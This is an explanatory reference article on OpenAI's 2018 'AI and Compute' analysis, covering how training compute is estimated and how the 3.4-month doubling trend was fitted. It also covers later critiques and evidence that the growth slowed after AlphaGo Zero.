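# OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" analysis and its case for progress through more computing power

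## Background: training runs, computing power and OpenAI in 2018

*AI and compute* is a short analysis of how much arithmetic goes into training AI systems, published on May 16, 2018 by OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT. It estimates that the arithmetic in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published equations linking a language model's errors to the computing power used to train it. In a common account of OpenAI's history, these two results are the main reason the laboratory set out to raise billions of dollars for computers. Checking that account requires defining some terms first.

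### Neural networks and training runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, and uses the parameters to compute other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat or a probability for every word that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first.

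Training is the search for better parameter values. A program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. A training run is this loop from the random starting values to the finished model, and it can last for days or months. Nobody writes the rules for a task such as recognizing a cat. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described the method as designing architectures that "can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data.

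Nearly all the arithmetic in the loop is multiplication and addition. A network consists of layers, and each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a parameter, and adds up the products. If the inputs are 3, 1, 2 and 5 and the parameters are 2, 4, 1 and 3, the unit computes 6 + 4 + 2 + 15 = 27, which takes four multiplications and three additions. Doing this at once for every unit in the layer and every example in the batch is called matrix multiplication. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic in training one layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but took only 61 percent of the training time. The few remaining operations were slow because the chip spent so long moving numbers in and out of memory. Counting operations is therefore a good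 way to measure how much calculation went into training a model, but not how long the training took.

For language models there is a handy rule for the count. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the network produces its output, which makes two operations. Working backward from the error costs twice as much, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on each layer's inputs, and each of those calculations is as large as the original one. Two plus four is six, so

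training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, derives the rule this way. The derivation leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the total unless the passages of text are very long.

### Why many chips can share the work

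The sum above can easily be split between two chips. One computes 6 + 4 = 10 while the other computes 2 + 15 = 17, and adding the results gives 27. Neither calculation depends on the other. Graphics processing units (GPUs) split up work in the same way inside a single chip. Engineers designed them for video games, which apply the same operation to huge numbers of pixels at once. Neural networks require very similar computation, according to the course notes *Large model training*.

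There are two common ways to divide a training run across chips. The simpler is to give every chip a full copy of the network and a different share of the batch, then combine the changes computed from each share. The other is to split the matrices, as in the sum of 10 and 17. Either way, the chips have to exchange results, and they sit idle if the links between them are slow. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works through a case with two chips that each hold half of two matrices. At the speeds assumed there, the lists split between the chips must be more than about 8,755 numbers long for the arithmetic to take longer than the exchange of results.

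Bigger networks keep chips busier, because doubling the width and height of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four. The difficulty is coordinating the chips. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes a large run as "a single synchronized calculation". A company could own many chips without knowing how to make them all work on one model, so OpenAI chose in 2018 to count the arithmetic behind individual models rather than the capacity of whole data centers.

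### Units, doubling times and logarithmic charts

In AI research, "compute" means calculation as a resource, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. A petaflop/s is a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a petaflop/s-day is the number of operations done at that speed in one day, much as a kilowatt-hour is the energy used at a rate of one kilowatt for an hour. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20.

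By the rule of six, training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, has a top speed of almost exactly 1 petaflop/s, so one chip at full speed would need 1.4 days. Real programs run much slower, and Ivanov and colleagues cite 30 percent of full speed for a well-optimized one. At that rate, training takes nearly five days on one chip, or 14 hours on eight chips if dividing the work loses no efficiency.

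A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at C₀ and has a doubling time d, then after a time t it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the largest training run in the world takes 1 petaflop/s-day and that figure doubles every six months, the largest run will take 4 petaflop/s-days after one year, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. If it doubles every two years, the classic pace of improvement in computer chips known as Moore's law, the largest run will take fewer than 6 after five years. Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in the forecast, which is why people have argued so much over a few months in OpenAI's estimate.

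On an ordinary chart, the run of 1,024 would be so high that the earlier ones would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic chart avoids this by using equal distances for equal multiplications. The vertical axis of OpenAI's chart goes from 0.0001 to 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a label at each hundredfold step. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The scale also makes errors less visible, since a point that is wrong by a factor of two moves by less than 4 percent of the axis's height.

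### OpenAI in early 2018

In 2018 OpenAI was a small nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had announced it in December 2015 with $1 billion in commitments from funders, and expected to spend very little of that in the first years. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had received much less, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. The tax figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show donations of $33.2 million in 2017, nearly all of its income, and expenses of $28.7 million. It started 2018 with net assets of $7.1 million. That February, OpenAI (2018) welcomed a group of new donors, said that it would spend more on staff and compute, and announced that Musk was leaving the board. The tax return for 2018, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists 113 employees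 and no revenue from products or services. The technical highlights it lists are a robot hand that could handle objects with unusual dexterity and a program that beat a team of very strong human players at the video game Dota 2. The Dota program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a score. The laboratory also did research on language but was not yet known for it.

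In its May 2018 analysis, OpenAI guessed that the hardware behind the largest training runs then had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. That was roughly equal to OpenAI's net assets at the start of the year. OpenAI could rent chips for much less, but it also estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, mostly because researchers were paying to use more chips. After two more years of that growth, the hardware for a single run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

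### The compute-centric theory in four claims

This point leads easily to the argument that AI progress comes mainly from more compute, and that a leading laboratory must therefore raise the money to buy it. This reference calls the argument the compute-centric theory, which is not OpenAI's term. The argument contains four claims.

1. Compute in the largest training runs is growing fast and can go on growing.
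2. Performance improves predictably with compute.
3. The lab with the most compute will therefore lead.
4. OpenAI must therefore raise capital on a scale no charity can.

People who cite the 2018 analysis tend to treat these claims as one. The claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the claims before it are true.

Testing Claim 1 means estimating the compute used to train many models, fitting a trend, and asking whether budgets, chip factories or electricity might stop it. Growth can also continue at a different pace. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about half the yearly factor that OpenAI reported in 2018.

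OpenAI's chart plots compute against time and does not measure performance, so however accurate it was, it could not support claim 2 by itself. Results had improved alongside larger training runs, better algorithms and more data, and OpenAI named all three as drivers of progress. It wrote that within many current domains "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance", but added that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of existing algorithms. To establish the link more firmly, researchers have to hold the method fixed, vary the compute, and predict the result of a larger run before doing it. They also have to define performance, because a model that is measurably better at predicting the next word may not be better at anything a customer would pay for.

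Claim 3 is about rivals, and its "therefore" needs more support, because a lab may know exactly what ten times the compute will do for its own next model and still lose to a competitor with a better idea. An appendix to the 2018 analysis includes an example. OpenAI estimated that the experiments in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Its estimate for Google's earlier neural translation system was 79, almost 900 times as much, yet the transformer mattered more. A defender of claim 3 can reply that Google published the transformer, so everyone could use it, and that once ideas circulate freely, compute is what still separates one lab from another. That may well be right, but it depends on secrecy and imitation, which a curve of compute against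 performance doesn't measure. OpenAI came closest to stating the claim in March 2019, when it wrote that the most impressive systems were the ones that consumed the most compute, though it gave new algorithms a share of the credit (OpenAI, 2019). Even then, it didn't predict which lab would win.

Claim 4 adds finance and an aim, because even if the lab with the most compute leads, OpenAI needs the money only if it ought to be among the leaders. OpenAI held that premise before any of the compute research, and wrote in its 2015 founding announcement of the need for "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all". The claim also depends on how much the computers cost, how much donors will give, and whether some other arrangement, such as public funding or a partnership, could have covered the gap. OpenAI stated its conclusion in 2019, when it wrote that it would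 have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, supercomputers and talented people. The founders may have reached it much sooner. OpenAI said in 2024 that they realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. If that date is right, they accepted claim 4 more than a year before the analysis that supposedly justified it. However, OpenAI gave this account in response to a lawsuit by Musk, and it had an interest in showing that the need was old and that Musk had recognized it.

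### Four dates

- May 2018: OpenAI publishes *AI and compute*.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces a "capped-profit" company, which can take money from investors but limits their returns.
- July 2019: Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion.
- January 2020: OpenAI researchers publish the scaling laws, the equations that relate a language model's errors to its size, its data and its training compute.

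OpenAI created its new company and secured Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019, before the scaling laws were public. The published equations therefore cannot have persuaded OpenAI's board or Microsoft, although early results may have circulated inside the laboratory before then.

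## How the 2018 analysis counted compute and fitted a trend

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote *AI and compute*. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI and later became chief executive of a rival laboratory, Anthropic. Hernandez had been a data scientist at the video game streaming site Twitch and had then helped the charitable funder Open Philanthropy with forecasting. In a May 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, he recalled that the analysis was his first project at OpenAI. He and Amodei estimated how much arithmetic went into training 15 AI systems, plotted the estimates on a logarithmic chart and drew one straight line through them.

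OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress. It chose to analyze compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to track. Hernandez told 80,000 Hours the result showed that compute deserved some attention, but not whether it mattered more than algorithms or data.

### What OpenAI counted

To track how fast AI's use of computing was growing, OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model, which it considered the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The speed of the best chip doesn't reflect a decision to use 800 chips instead of two. The size of the biggest data center includes too much, because a company can fill a huge building with thousands of unrelated jobs, most of which may be running finished models for customers.

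OpenAI counted every operation as one, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can do more operations per second on less precise numbers, so a laboratory that switches to them can raise its count without spending more. OpenAI left out ensembles, in which researchers train several models and combine their answers. But it counted all 12,800 networks tried in Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which a program proposed designs for image-recognition networks and trained each one to see how well it worked. OpenAI's estimate of 22 petaflop/s-days for this point on the chart is therefore for the whole project. Training each network took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days on average, less than training AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition network that opens the trend in 2012.

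OpenAI charted a result only if it was fairly well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI applied the second condition loosely, including DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, even though it used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, one two-hundredth of AlexNet's figure from the year before. But the condition still excluded much important work. An appendix lists some of it, including the first generative adversarial networks of 2014, pairs of networks that compete to produce convincing images. They used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, about as much as AlexNet, although the fitted line had risen more than fiftyfold since AlexNet. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, used less than 0.00045.

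The third condition excluded training runs that companies kept private. OpenAI acknowledged that runs as large as the largest on its chart might already be happening inside commercial products. The trend line therefore describes the largest runs that people had published and discussed.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

AlexNet is a good example because its designers published enough for OpenAI to estimate its compute in two ways. The first is to count operations. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition, or 1.5 billion operations. Including the work backward from the error triples that, which gives the same factor of six as the rule for language models. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the program went through it 90 times:

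0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure is 0.0054, probably because it rounded the inputs when it printed them.

The second way starts from the hardware. AlexNet's designers wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work at 33 percent of that speed:

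2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI reported this as 0.0058, the result if utilization is exactly one third. The two estimates are within 10 percent of each other.

OpenAI based the 33 percent on its own experience, and the figure is close to the 30 percent that Ivanov and colleagues cite. It assumed 17 percent for ordinary processors. OpenAI preferred to count operations and did so for most papers, but it used chip time for what it called a significant minority. It used both methods where it could, and in most cases it also checked with the researchers who built the system. The appendix gives both results, in petaflop/s-days, for five systems.

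| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | recognizing images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (2014) | translating text | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (2014) | recognizing images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (2015) | transcribing speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The two methods' estimates differ most for Neural Architecture Search, by a factor of 1.4. This is slightly closer agreement than the assumptions justify. If the operation counts are right, the chips ran at about 23 percent of top speed for Neural Architecture Search and 62 percent for DeepSpeech2, so assuming 33 percent for every system can put an estimate off by nearly a factor of two. (OpenAI assumed 50 percent for DeepSpeech2.) The Seq2Seq calculation also contains a slip, as its printed inputs multiply to 0.13 instead of 0.085.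 Errors of this size are well within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI aimed for. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used the same two methods on a much larger set of systems. It tried both on a few papers, and the results differed by up to about a factor of two.

Compute for Google's 2016 neural translation system was harder to estimate. Its published training run used 96 chips for nine days, which comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days at 33 percent utilization. But the version Google put into production was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text, and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32. This is halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, a sensible guess when there is no reason to prefer either end. The result was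 79 petaflop/s-days, the largest estimate worked out in the appendix. The figure would be about 24 if the true multiplier was 10, and about 240 if it was 100. That range alone takes up the whole stated margin of error, before accounting for any uncertainty about utilization.

The most important point on the chart is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training compute is the top end of the 300,000-fold increase, but OpenAI did not publish a calculation for it in the appendix or elsewhere.

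### From 15 points to a doubling time

Fitting the trend means finding the straight line that passes closest to the points on the logarithmic chart. If C is compute and t is time in months, the line is

log₂ C = a + t/d,

where a sets the height of the line and d is the doubling time. Each extra d months adds one to the logarithm, which doubles C. OpenAI found d = 3.43 months and published no margin of error for it.

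The other headline number, an increase of more than 300,000 times, comes from comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlexNet. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by AlexNet's 0.0054 gives about 344,000, or about 321,000 using the chip-time figure of 0.0058. The two headline numbers are consistent. A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take 62 months. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later. At that pace compute grows about 11.5 times a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10. All of the growth therefore took place in a little over five years and ended in 2017, though people usually describe the trend as running from 2012 to 2018.

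Counting errors could hardly have produced such a rise. If OpenAI had overestimated AlphaGo Zero's compute by a factor of three and underestimated AlexNet's by the same factor, the true increase would be about 36,000 times and the doubling time 4.0 months. If both errors went the other way, the doubling time would be 2.8 months. The choice of systems is a stronger reason to doubt the 3.4-month doubling time.

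OpenAI later corrected figures in the post's main text. It first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, which would have produced only 12-fold growth over the period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after the post, preserves this wording. The note under the chart already gave 3.43 months. By November 2019, the main text gave 3.4 months and a two-year doubling under Moore's law, which would have produced 7-fold growth. OpenAI added a footnote labeled "correction" to the sentence.

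The first change only made the text agree with the chart, since 3.43 rounds to 3.4. Over five years, the difference between 3.4 and 3.5 months is a factor of about 1.4, less than the uncertainty in a single data point. The second change replaced the 18-month version of Moore's law, a popular variant about computing performance, with the usual version, in which the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Neither change affected the data, though the second made AI's growth look somewhat more exceptional.

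### What drove the growth

OpenAI divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning, which made any of the plotted results difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, few groups had the software to train on many chips, so most results used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. From 2014 to 2016, the big projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast. Adding more chips then brought little benefit, because splitting a batch among more chips requires a larger batch to keep them all busy, and past a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the network learns from each step.

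In 2016 and 2017 researchers found ways around this, such as training with much bigger batches. Architecture search can use any number of chips, because each candidate network trains separately. Expert iteration can too. In this method, a program looks ahead for better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network learns to imitate them. Google had also begun to use TPUs, chips it designed for neural networks, and the links between chips had become faster.

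OpenAI gave some credit to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The figures in the appendix are consistent with this. AlexNet trained on two chips for 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search used 800 chips for 28 days. That is 400 times as many chips running for about 5 times as long, but each chip's top speed was only 2.7 times as high. Together, these factors increased compute roughly 5,400 times.

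Of the post's findings, this one bears most directly on money. A laboratory can keep up with growth that comes from better chips on a steady budget by replacing its equipment every few years, but when growth comes from more chips, its spending has to rise almost as fast as the compute. OpenAI did not explicitly describe this as a problem for itself.

### The forecast and the call to prepare

OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it would continue. It had three reasons. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. The new ways of using many chips could in principle be combined to multiply their effects, so a laboratory might run an architecture search in which every candidate also trains on a very large batch. And most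 neural-network computing went into inference, the running of finished models, so companies with big fleets of inference chips could turn some of them over to training. Hernandez gave 80,000 Hours an example of how large those fleets might get, recalling that around 2013 or 2014 people at Google worked out that if perhaps a fifth of searches came by voice, the company would have to double its data centers just to run the speech model.

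However, OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency. It added that the absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. That is 200,000 times $5 million, a middling guess at what OpenAI meant by hardware costing "single digit millions". If spending started at $5 million and grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years.

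Carey did this calculation more carefully two months after the post. He took AlphaGo Zero's total cost as about $10 million, allowed for chips getting cheaper, and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If the richest technology companies could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, they could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1 percent of American output, as the United States did on the atomic bomb, could keep up for five or six. Special chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend had to end within about a decade at most, and he called these estimates upper bounds.

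Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, made bolder claims in person than OpenAI made in the post. Carey quotes him telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware, which would have multiplied the compute used in the largest training run by another 200,000. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Brockman also used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

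Garfinkel argued that the same data can easily support the opposite conclusion. For example, if the progress of 2012 to 2017 depended on a 300,000-fold increase in compute, and that increase can't continue, progress should slow. Hernandez accepted this logic when 80,000 Hours raised a similar objection. He still saw the result as a modest reason to expect more progress, but he thought a person's view would depend heavily on their prior beliefs. That seems right, because the chart doesn't measure performance and so can't show which reading is correct.

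OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use of AI at once. The post closes by inviting readers to apply for jobs, including in policy research and infrastructure. It neither mentions raising capital nor argues that the laboratory with the most compute will win.

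### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, a very early neural network. Girish Sastry and colleagues used the same methods and, where they could, rebuilt the old programs to count the operations. They found compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. Hernandez described the result to 80,000 Hours as "a clear kink". He credited it to AlexNet, which beat older image-recognition systems by so much that people could see commercial uses coming. Compute could then grow faster than the number of trained researchers, because a doctorate takes years, while graphics chips were already plentiful in gaming machines and cloud data centers.

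The growth rates before and after 2012 differ so much that even large errors in the estimates would not erase the contrast. Doubling every two years for 53 years multiplies compute by about 95 million. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew by a factor of 300,000 in a tenth of the time. For the older systems, OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right, since computers varied so much and many papers omitted details of their equipment. If the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, the doubling time before 2012 could be anything from about 19 to 32 months. Even the longest doubling time consistent with the later data is far shorter than that.

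OpenAI also concluded from the addendum that the booms and busts in AI funding had made little difference to the compute used for training. The evidence is thin. Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers behind the addendum, and the chart has nothing between the perceptron and NETtalk, a mid-1980s program that learned to read English text aloud, so it has no data from the 1970s, when AI funding first collapsed. It also leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which OpenAI acknowledged had attracted much of the investment in that era. A straight line through so few points would look much the same whether or not the funding crises had affected compute.

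The addendum extended the chart backward only. Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, noted that it still lacked the best-known systems of the previous year or so: Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's own GPT-2, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The newest point was AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, from December 2017. The 3.4-month doubling was therefore nearly two years old in late 2019, though readers could easily have taken it for a current measurement. OpenAI had changed its policy advice, however, and now urged governments to consider giving more money to academic researchers, who were falling behind industry as experiments became more expensive. Hernandez made the same case to 80,000 Hours by comparing big computers to particle accelerators, which he did not want only in private hands. He also said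 that the head of a chip company could show the graph to investors as proof of demand.

### How much the slope depends on a few systems

Growth sped up sharply during the period, which a single doubling time does not show. More than two thirds of the doublings took place in the last third of the period. DeepSpeech2, the largest run on the chart as of December 2015, used 0.30 petaflop/s-days, 56 times AlexNet's figure. That is 5.8 doublings in 39 months, or one every 6.7 months. From DeepSpeech2 to AlphaGo Zero, compute rose about 6,200 times in 22 months, with a doubling time of less than two months. The same analysis done at the end of 2015 would have found growth half as fast as the 2018 analysis did.

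The six plotted results from 2016 and 2017 also came from very few organizations. Google built three (the translation system, Neural Architecture Search and an image-recognition network called Xception), its sister company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and OpenAI built a program that played one-on-one matches of Dota 2. The steep part of the line therefore mostly reflects what one corporate group chose to spend. Google also made its own chips and did not have to pay cloud prices for them, so its willingness to run enormous experiments was weak evidence of what everyone else would do.

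Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because a few outliers are likely to dominate the result. Their own trend for record-setting systems from 2015 to 2022 was noticeably slower when they included AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero had made OpenAI's trend steeper, because it came near the end of the 2018 data rather than near the beginning.

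The number of machine-learning experiments was growing quickly in these years, and the largest of many experiments tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. Some of the rise in the record size would therefore have happened even if the typical experiment had not changed.

Sevilla and colleagues found 31 systems from the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, which suggests that OpenAI's fit was not a fluke of picking 15 systems. They also gave a 95 percent range of 2.8 to 6.2 months, which OpenAI's chart lacked. Compute grows about 20 times a year at 2.8 months and about 4 times a year at 6.2 months, so the data were consistent with very different futures. The data did establish that the largest published training runs had grown enormously since 2012, and much faster than chips had improved. For that purpose, it was reasonable to look only at the systems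 that used the most compute. Extending the line was much riskier. According to Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute record did not double even once in the next three years.

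## Whether compute kept doubling every 3.4 months

Compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. The record for the largest published training run hardly moved for almost four years after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and growth since then has been slower than the trend OpenAI reported. How much slower is uncertain, because the estimate depends on which systems are included in the fit, and two Go programs from 2017 can change it a good deal.

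### The record after AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov estimated the compute behind large experiments from 2018 to early 2021 and added them to OpenAI's chart. The largest was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The compute used by the largest experiment had doubled about ten times in the three years before 2018, but it less than doubled in the next three. The largest run in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on the trend. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million and that a run that size would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

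The result depended partly on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. An earlier estimate that training it took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP had suggested that the trend was roughly continuing. That estimate assumed that each of 600 versions of the program had trained on 16 TPUs for 14 days, which is one reading of an ambiguous sentence in a DeepMind blog post. Lyzhov thought the 14 days covered all the versions together, and used figures from DeepMind's later journal paper to get 2 × 10^23. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, and cut the estimate to 6 × 10^22. This correction slightly strengthened the case against the trend, but the highest and lowest estimates for AlphaStar still differ by a factor of 40, far more than the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI allowed for.

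In 2018, Greg Brockman forecast to Congress that the trend would continue for five more years, which would have meant a 200,000-fold increase in compute. The actual increase was far smaller. Five years later, the largest known training run was GPT-4, which a 2024 Epoch AI analysis put at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 125 times the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

The trend stopped before any experiment came near Carey's upper limit of $20 billion. AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost about $35 million at public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, whereas the trend implied that costs would rise tenfold every year or so.

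Sevilla and colleagues suggest several other causes. One is the global chip shortage, though it began in 2020 and can't explain 2018 or 2019. Another is that the largest models no longer fit on one chip, and splitting them up took specialist teams. Budgets may also have been tighter than Carey's upper limit, and companies may have kept some large training runs secret.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 well-known systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted lines to the logarithm of their training compute, as OpenAI had done. To get a margin of error, they repeated each fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. For the 93 systems from AlexNet to February 2022, they found that compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.9 to 6.8. At that rate, compute grows about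 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 times for OpenAI's line.

The same group got a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years OpenAI studied, so different counting methods don't explain the gap. The group offers two explanations. There may have been a single trend that slowed after 2017. Or a few companies may have begun training much larger models in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo, while everyone else carried on as before. These models used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. In that case, OpenAI's line would have run from ordinary systems in 2012 to the much larger models in 2017, making it steeper than the trend for ordinary systems. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95 percent ranges.

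| Systems | AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | AlphaZero to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| Ordinary | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| Very large | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

In the top row, compute doubles every 3.7 months in one period and every 4.5 months in the next, but only every 5.7 months over the whole. The overall doubling time is longer than either because the second trend line starts below the end of the first. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. The very large systems had raised the end of the first line, and for ordinary systems alone the drop is only about a factor of five.

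Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation because, under it, ordinary systems keep nearly the same pace throughout, and because the giant runs seem to reflect a sudden jump in what companies would pay. But they picked out the very large systems by eye and chose a numerical cutoff afterward to match, and almost any straight line can be made to fit by moving awkward points into a separate group. They tried other cutoffs, which gave doubling times of 10.3 to 11.6 months for very large systems from 2016 on, but said they were not confident in the distinction. Under either explanation, 3.4 months was a poor guide to the largest runs after 2017, so the choice between them hardly matters for claim 1.

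### How two Go programs tilt the line

AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as anything before it, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that in October. A commenter on *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, a 2022 post by Sevilla's group, noticed how much the slope of the trend line depends on where these two systems fall in the period. AlphaGo Zero made OpenAI's line steeper because it came at the end of the data, but in a fit of very large systems from 2015 to 2022, both programs make the line flatter because they fall in the first half.

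For example, if five yearly results grow exactly tenfold a year, making the last one 100 times too large raises the fitted growth rate to 25-fold a year. Making the second one 100 times too large instead lowers the rate to about sixfold.

The commenter added that, in the group's data, no system used more compute than AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. Carey's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero implies that GPT-3 used about twice as much compute in 2020. By either account, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled at most once in the first three years.

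In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It left out the two Go programs, partly because most of their compute had gone into simulating games. Growth in compute slowed to 4.2 times a year after 2018, or to 3.3 times with the Go programs included. Leaving them out makes sense for a forecast of language models, but a history of the largest runs has to include them because DeepMind did use that compute.

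Epoch AI tentatively suggests that compute grew quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, and that growth slowed once experiments reached about 10^22 FLOP and researchers began to need large dedicated clusters of chips.

### What staying on the line would have cost

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the cost of continuing the trend in a 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*. They used Google's cloud price for TPUs running at top speed, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At the end of 2021, a model on the trend line would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. The cost would have passed that of the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, by May 2023, and the annual output of the United States in June 2026.

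Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would have run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centers, a figure they thought was probably too high. Even with that many chips, by December 2025 one model on the trend line would have needed every data-center chip in the world for three years.

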